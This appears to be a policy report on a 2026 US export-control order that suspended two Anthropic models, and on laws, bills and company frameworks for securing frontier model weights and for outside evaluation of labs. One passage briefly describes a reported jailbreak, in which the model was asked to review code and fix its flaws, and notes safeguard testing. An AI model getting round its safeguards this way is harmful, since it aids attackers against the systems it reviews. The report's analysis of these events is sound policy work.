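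The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing because he didn't want to endanger America's lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The final text states that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

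Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, saw a drawback: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label formally requires nothing of a company, so its importance depends on how other officials use it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out. If they take part, sensitive details of their models will accumulate in federal systems, which could attract attackers. On 5 June, Trump separately signed a memorandum telling defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The memorandum came closest of the government's June measures to addressing model theft, and it relied on technical help and shared information.

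### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a much smaller group. The American government and AISI had both reviewed Fable beforehand. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

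Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that users could get round the safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. This comes from the most detailed account of the episode, Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed people on both sides. On Friday 12 June, senior officials held three calls with Amodei and urged him to withdraw Fable. He replied that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and made no promise.

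The two sides disagree about how much choice Anthropic had. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. By the Anthropic side's account, officials first asked for Amodei around noon, reached him within 75 minutes, and sent a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm. Both descriptions could fit those events, since about four hours is enough time for long arguments followed by an ultimatum. Even by the government's account, Anthropic had less than a working day to respond.

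In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule also applied inside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as a "deemed export".

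Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. Checking who logs in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warned that many companies' internal tools send requests to a model automatically, including on behalf of foreign staff.

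The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port where inspectors can check serial numbers. That is a good objection to controls on published weights, but a closed model runs on servers its developer controls or rents. Lutnick's letter worked within hours because Anthropic could switch the models off centrally.

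The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

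### A private letter instead of a public rule

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing lists of items and the destinations for which each needs a licence. An "is-informed" letter is a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, can send one under the regulation Lutnick cited if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.

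Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. It had never sent one covering all foreigners. Lutnick also relied on a 2018 law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, an export-control expert told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

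In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts, which left Anthropic little to dispute. He explained how to apply for a licence, but six days later two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), still had to ask him what criteria would decide an application, how long a decision would take and who in the administration could restore access. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped a consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 law requires, and offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

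Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found several weak points:

- Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no code or technology changed hands.
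- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
- The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but the order applied to all of them.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the June 2026 order was plausible but the facts were murky. Legion LegalTech, a business customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, which may have left the court with little to decide. An official can therefore impose such an order and lift it before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

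### Why the government acted

The jailbreak is the best-supported explanation for the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass, and that recalling models by this standard would stop every lab from releasing anything.

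Officials thought the problem was more serious. A White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". People familiar with the government's thinking said other companies had raised concerns too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, denied that the jailbreak was minor and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it. The officials also knew that Amodei had compared the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and couldn't understand why he wouldn't take down a model with a known weakness.

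A bypass can be real and still make little difference to attackers. Measuring the difference would require giving the same hacking tasks to Fable with the bypass and to rival models without it, then publishing the results. If Fable did no better, the shutdown deprived customers of a useful model while attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If it did much better, the government had a reason to act quickly, because Mythos Preview had been months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. The four members of Congress asked for such a comparison. The NSA's benchmark could have provided one, but it wasn't due until 1 August.

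The second explanation is that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one unnamed person. It was unclear which organisation was involved, how it had gained access or why the White House suspected it. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

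The suspicion of Chinese access is plausible, since contractors had used Mythos Preview without permission for two weeks in April. But Lutnick's reference to military intelligence in China doesn't confirm it. The regulation requires a risk of diversion, so he would have had to cite one whether or not anybody had used the model. Stronger safeguards on Fable also would have done little about a group that had gained access to Mythos, which lacked some of those safeguards. If Chinese access was an important reason for the order, the government either dealt with it in private or only partly addressed it in the published conditions.

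Some critics suspect that the administration wanted leverage over a company it disliked. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was suing over the dispute when the letter arrived. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that this history leaves little reason to give officials the benefit of the doubt. The center imagines a president secretly giving one party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back one lab's release while letting a competitor go ahead.

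Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The speed of the withdrawal gives his denial some support, as does the fact that officials also restricted OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon contract. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The evidence doesn't show that the order was punishment. But Lutnick could act without publishing his evidence or applying a common test, so outsiders couldn't rule out punishment, and a future official with worse motives could use the same procedure.

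### OpenAI and the framework nobody may read

OpenAI limited the release of its next model without receiving an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

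The twelve-day delay was short, and OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns. OpenAI had also just seen its main competitor lose its best product overnight, so the delay was "voluntary" only in a qualified sense. The executive order did not require the delay, which is the defensive behaviour Leicht describes. The order's promise not to create compulsory licensing covers only that part of the order, and Lutnick had already shown that he could use a different law.

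The voluntary framework due on 1 August was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. The government finished it at about that time and briefed selected companies on 4 August, but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework is unclassified, although the benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified. A White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the administration would "broadcast" the framework to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed unknowns including which models it covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

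The government could reasonably keep the benchmark secret, because the test tasks might teach attackers something and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Neither reason applies to rules about deadlines, confidentiality or the choice of trusted partners. Companies outside the briefings can't tell whether the rules apply to them or what complying would cost. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. No evidence shows that the framework favours the largest labs, but keeping it secret still gives an advantage to the companies that have read it.

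### What allies learned

British customers lost access to Fable along with everyone else, even though British testers had examined it before its launch. Woodward and Rogoyski, two researchers at the University of Surrey, present the order as a warning to every country without a frontier lab. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without notice or contractual remedy. Buying through a large cloud platform didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic itself and cut off every platform at once. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure hadn't covered a supplier that was working normally but legally barred from serving anyone.

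They argue that advanced AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, because it can find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that a foreign government can now withdraw it within days. Attackers will still have open models and ordinary commercial accounts. They conclude that an ally could face AI-assisted attacks after its own defenders have lost their best tools.

Woodward and Rogoyski concede that this danger is mostly in the future. Nineteen days without Fable is also a short time for a hospital or bank that can switch to an older model. But the allies worry about the next order, which might last longer or come during a crisis. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made a similar point before the June G7 summit, according to The State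 of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

Few countries can respond by building their own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and keeping up costs more every year. Even national projects often depend on the United States. In one index, about 70 per cent of sovereign-AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

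Woodward and Rogoyski make the more modest recommendation that countries run their own copies of open-weight or licensed models on computers they control, and use them for sensitive public services. A country could do this for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also want allies to negotiate guaranteed access to the best American models. A government using a year-old model can still sort security alerts and review code, but it may struggle against an attacker with a newer one.

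They compare AI to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. If allies respond to the Anthropic order in the same way, America will lose some of the influence that made the order effective. In *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (Axios, 2026), Martin Chorzempa, who studies export controls, says that such controls always encourage alternative suppliers. Many of the cheapest alternatives in AI are Chinese, so an order meant to keep a model away from China could win customers for Chinese labs.

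The parallel isn't perfect. A satellite system can last for decades, whereas an AI model is out of date within a year or two, so duplicating frontier AI would be a much larger commitment. American labs also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them good reason to oppose long shutdowns, although Anthropic's objections didn't prevent one in June.

### How far the case supports each side

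Critics of concentrated control see the order as confirmation that a few officials can stop a model's release worldwide in an afternoon, on evidence the public can't see. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, criticizes the government for choosing "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The effects outlasted the order. Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models, OpenAI accepted a staged release, and the rules for later releases remain private.

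Defenders of the government can reply that the restriction lasted less than three weeks and ended in an agreement. Anthropic restored Fable with new filters that block more hacking tasks, promised the government access to models before release, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. If a truly dangerous bypass had appeared two days after a launch, a process that took months would have been too slow to help.

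At first, the new, stronger filters also caught some routine programming work, which Anthropic passed to its older Opus 4.8 model. Nobody has published a measurement of how much harder the filters made it to misuse Fable. It is fair to credit the order with changing Anthropic's behaviour, but much harder to say how many attacks that change prevented.

Neither side can use the case to prove much about theft. The government did not allege that anyone had copied the weights, and none of the reported conditions required Anthropic to guard them better. An SL5 facility would have made no difference, because a foreign customer with a working jailbreak needs only a login. The order also does not show that requiring upload caps or isolated networks would lead officials to choose a lab's customers.

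The order gives some support to a broader worry that officials will use a power granted for one danger against another. Lutnick responded to a complaint about a public model's safeguards by using a regulation written to keep goods from foreign spies. An earlier attempt to control frontier models under the same body of law dealt much more closely with theft. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that put model weights under export control for the first time, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

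| | Framework of January 2025 | Letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Access to two named models |
| Who could read it | Anyone | Anthropic, until the press obtained a copy |
| Treatment of allies | Preferential access for 18 close allies | No exemption at first |
| How it ended | The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main duties took effect | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

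The earlier framework shows that a government can write a general, public rule about weights without choosing a particular lab's customers. But countries outside the favoured 18 resented their place in the ranking, and when the Commerce Department dropped the rule, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

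## Laws and bills that require labs to secure their models

After the Commerce Department dropped its rule on model weights, the broadest American laws on securing them were California's, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect a year later. The European Union has a stricter law, and Congress has told the Pentagon to write security rules for its AI suppliers. Some of these laws require a lab to protect its models, while others mainly require it to describe how it does so.

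### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection against unauthorised access, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded hackers who often work for states. SB 53 doesn't specify which attackers a lab must stop.

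California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its security clause applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the framework to describe the company's approach to securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

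The clause usefully covers insiders by including "internal" parties. But the law doesn't define "unreleased". If the word means weights that nobody has published, the clause covers models like Claude Fable, which customers use only through an interface. If it means models that haven't launched, the clause leaves out most of what the labs sell. The clause also doesn't mention training methods or other know-how.

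The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing could train a dangerous model without having to publish a security plan. Thieves look for the weakest lab, so this exemption makes more sense as relief for small businesses than as protection against theft. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

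A lab doesn't even have to report every theft. California's SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a lab discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, but nobody had been hurt, it would have no duty to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, although advocates of national-security protection fear this kind of theft most. If somebody later died in an attack that used the model, the lab would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it may never learn that its model was used.

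The law is better at protecting employees who speak up. A lab may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe so. Large developers must also let these staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Because the law creates no inspectors, it matters that a security engineer who knows the lab is ignoring its own published plan can report this outside the company.

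New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a more demanding bill. The bill applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised it for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections and forbidding the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

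The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's clause on weights almost word for word. It requires slightly more detail and gives labs 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But it also copies California's definition of such an incident, so the lab in the example above could stay silent in New York too.

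New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Large developers must file a statement of ownership and contacts with the office every two years and help pay its costs. The office can consider extra reporting requirements, which might let it cover silent thefts. It would have more trouble imposing something like SL3, because the act requires labs to describe their security practices but sets no minimum.

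Both laws let a company black out parts of its framework to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security. The company must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That would have been a sensible compromise, since the details could help a competent regulator as well as a thief.

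### Europe and the Pentagon

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty applies regardless of a company's revenue.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

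The code's security chapter requires each signatory to set a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The signatory must meet the goal through measures such as encrypting the weights, restricting access to them and checking the backgrounds of staff who could reach them, or through equally effective alternatives. It must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

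The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This is reasonable because protecting such a model no longer achieves much, but it depends on comparing the two models fairly.

American federal law is narrower. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write the resulting requirements into contracts. A lab with no defence contract has no duties under the section, however dangerous its models are. The framework has to address theft, tampering, and risks from insiders and suppliers, with stronger protection where a theft would do more damage to national security. It covers source code and development methods as well as weights, including some of the know-how that the state laws leave out.

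| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code | US defence act, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has security duties** | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Companies that supply or host AI for the Pentagon |
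| **What they must protect** | Unreleased weights, as their own framework describes | The same | The model and its physical infrastructure | Weights, code and development methods |
| **Against whom** | "Internal or external parties" | The same | Under the code: non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Insiders and outside attackers, according to risk |
| **Who checks** | No inspector; the attorney general can sue | A state office reviews reports; the attorney general can sue | The EU's AI Office | The Pentagon, through contracts |
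| **Cost of a breach** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Contract penalties or lost business |

The fines differ enough to change a company's decisions. In the earlier example, the strong security package cost a lab $700 million more than it saved. A $1 million fine would hardly persuade the lab to buy the package, even if the fine were certain without it. The maximum European fine for a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, so a 47 per cent chance of paying it would make the package worth buying. This assumes that the AI Office would treat the lack of such a package as a violation, and the word "adequate" is open to interpretation.

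### What the companies' own frameworks promise

California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the strength of these laws depends heavily on what companies write in them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the frameworks of 12 companies in the fullest assessment so far. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. A firm commitment earned a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

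Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low marks can't all be blamed on an unrealistic standard. The results on security were uneven:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| A description of how secure the model must be as it becomes more capable | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta, 75%; OpenAI, 10% |
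| A measurable security target | Google DeepMind, 50% | Ten of the 12 companies, 0% |
| Security measures, with evidence that they are sufficient | Amazon, 74% | Anthropic and OpenAI, 40%; Meta, 10%; xAI and Naver, 0% |
| Outside verification that the measures are sufficient | Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% | No other company described a substantial process |

A framework needs to set a security target and explain how the lab will reach it. Google DeepMind did well on targets because it referred to RAND's security levels and gave reasons for choosing them. Amazon spent almost three pages on details such as its encryption standards. Meta set a fairly clear target but said little about how it would reach it. OpenAI described many of its measures without saying what level of security would be enough. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", a promise that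 a court would find hard to enforce.

The grades measure documents, so we can't use them to tell which lab would be hardest to steal from. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong defences would score badly if its framework were vague, and that a company could score well by making promises it doesn't keep. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that got the highest mark for describing its security targets. They graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

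A law that relies on companies' frameworks depends on how those frameworks are worded, though, and fining companies for broken promises gives them a reason to promise less. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from dropping its lists of required controls, as Anthropic did in early 2026. But a company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see what it dropped.

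The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues graded said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. If a framework under SB 53 contained a similar clause, its developer could weaken security without rewriting or violating the framework.

It is also unclear which of a company's promises count under SB 53. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's older policy instead because they found it more comprehensive, and they note that it remains unclear what violates the California law. If courts hold a company only to its compliance document, it could make more ambitious promises in other documents without being held to them.

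The best argument for this kind of law is that it can adapt to new risks. A legislature that listed controls in 2024 might have left out limits on AI agents, which by 2026 could do as much damage as a careless employee. Published frameworks also let customers and researchers compare companies, as SaferAI did. But a law could let companies choose their controls and still specify which attackers those controls must stop, and SB 1047 came close to doing this.

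### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give the federal government much more power over frontier models, *The strongest AI bills yet* reported on 4 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
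| **Main sponsors** | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests the models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| **Power over release** | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No release of an advanced model without approval | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

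Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, and the bill has changed since. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the July version as including independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state rules. Obernolte isn't formally attached to the revised bill, so the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor.

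As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills requires labs to protect weights from theft, screen staff or submit to security inspections. Their comparison is brief, so the bills may contain provisions they didn't mention, and a regulator might use the SAFE AI Act's binding standards to require such protection. But the powers they do describe mainly concern what a model can do and whether a company may use or release it.

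Those powers wouldn't stop a spy from stealing a model while it waits for approval, and a lab that isn't allowed to release a dangerous model still has to guard it. The SAFE AI Act at least requires tests before a lab uses a model internally, so officials would learn about the models most worth stealing. The act's resident evaluators would also be insiders with access to the models, so the lab or the government would have to screen them.

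The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin around July 2028, well after the date when Anthropic thinks AI might be able to do the work of large research teams. Until then, the government could stop a model but would lack most of the testing system meant to inform that decision. Critics saw a similar problem in the June export-control order.

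The White House is moving faster on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The effect on security will depend on what the auditors must examine, because an auditor who studies a model's behaviour may never check how the lab protects the weights.

### Does any law require protection against states?

No law in force sets a general requirement that frontier labs be able to keep out a hostile state. Under California's law, a lab can write in its framework that it doesn't try to stop foreign intelligence services, and it faces no penalty if it follows the rest of the framework. The laws punish a company more readily for misleading the public about its security than for having weak security and admitting it.

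Europe comes closest to requiring labs to protect their models from foreign states. The code of practice requires companies to consider the attackers they expect, and it would be odd for a leading lab not to expect foreign spies. The AI Office could ask Anthropic how the code allows it not to aim for security against determined states and sophisticated insiders. Demanding that Anthropic keep such attackers out would be harder, because no lab can currently do that, so a strict reading of the law would amount to a ban on frontier models. Until the technology improves, "adequate" will probably mean good protection against criminals and ordinary insiders, with some effort to slow down a state.

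The Pentagon's framework could require stricter security for the models the Pentagon buys, because defence officials have access to intelligence about foreign attackers and can refuse to sign a contract. But the same contracts can weaken public oversight, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A lab might protect its weights better but have to tell Californians less about the risks.

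An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required American companies to tell the federal government how they protected their models' weights. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought this duty could gradually develop into standards like RAND's, with help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State laws have since restored part of the duty to disclose, but they don't yet specify how strong the protection must be.

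## Ways to protect AI while limiting concentrated control

A law that specifies how strong the protection must be would also have to settle who inspects the labs, who may stop a release and who sees the evidence. Each measure in it can be judged by how much harder it makes theft, and by who gains a veto or can no longer see what is happening. An upload cap does well on both counts because it delays a thief by weeks and gives nobody a say over the lab's customers. Requiring officials to approve every customer does badly on both, because it gives them a veto and doesn't hinder a spy who has stolen the weights and so doesn't need an account.

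### Limits on the government

In June, Anthropic got a few hours' notice of the export-control order and no supporting facts. Congress could preserve the government's power to act that fast while limiting how it is used. An official could, for example, halt a release at once, but the order would lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. The official would have to give the lab written reasons and show any secret evidence to the judge and to a lawyer for the lab who held a security clearance. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this rule it would have needed a judge's extension.

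Reviews before release need a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. An agency can block a model by doing nothing if silence counts as refusal, so treating silence as consent would force it to make and defend a decision to block. A cautious agency may then refuse any model it hasn't finished testing, but publishing the number of refusals would at least make that habit visible. These procedures don't prevent theft, but they make it less risky to give officials other powers.

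Leicht wanted Congress to pass a modest law quickly, even if waiting would produce a better one, because every new scare gives the executive branch another chance to act alone. He also warned that laws Congress passes during a scare, such as the PATRIOT Act of 2001, have often given the executive more power.

Leicht also proposes keeping civilian agencies involved alongside the intelligence services, so that politicians can still oversee decisions and correct them. His example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which seemed close to being shut down before officials revived it for its expertise. CAISI could run the unclassified tests and publish the results, while the NSA contributed attack methods it must keep secret. But involving a civilian agency would not guarantee restraint, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the letter in June. The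 deadlines and the judge probably matter more than which agency does the testing.

The most effective government help against theft would not require power over releases. When Gekker and colleagues asked specialists to rank priorities for AI security, they ranked a national policy for deterring foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by dedicated systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports. Deterrence targets the thief instead of the lab, but it works only if someone detects the theft and identifies the thief.

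The same goes for test attacks by government hackers. A law could require them to report what they find to the lab and its auditor, and forbid them to pass it to the officials who review releases. This separation would be imperfect, because an official who hears that a lab has weak security will find it hard to disregard. If a lab's security is dangerously weak, a regulator should be able to act on it, but through a published security standard that applies to every lab.

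### Letting outsiders in

Outside security auditors test whether somebody could steal a model, while outside evaluators study how it behaves. Most of the recent progress has been in outside evaluation.

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, set out what such access should involve. The signatories include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, who co-wrote the case for a national superintelligence project. They signed as individuals, but their support shows that people who worry about Chinese espionage can also want outside evaluators working inside the labs.

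In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so we can compare them with the letter.

| What the letter asks for | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
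| No payment that depends on the findings | No payment at all; OpenAI provides computing, devices and a workspace |
| Redactions only for a limited time and for critical interests | OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information" |
| Public release of findings | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Unfiltered contact with the board | The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

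Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the thezvi blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and praised most of the choices, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

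Some of these limits are better security measures than others. Keeping even friendly outsiders off Slack is defensible after the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal messaging system. Making those outsiders report their conversations does much less to prevent theft, since OpenAI has already screened them, but it does let managers see which employees are talking to them.

The ban on publishing anything about internal models is the most harmful restriction, because the public knows least about those models. OpenAI could reasonably delay publishing findings about a model until its release. A regulator could also receive the full report, so that its outside readers aren't limited to a committee of OpenAI's foundation.

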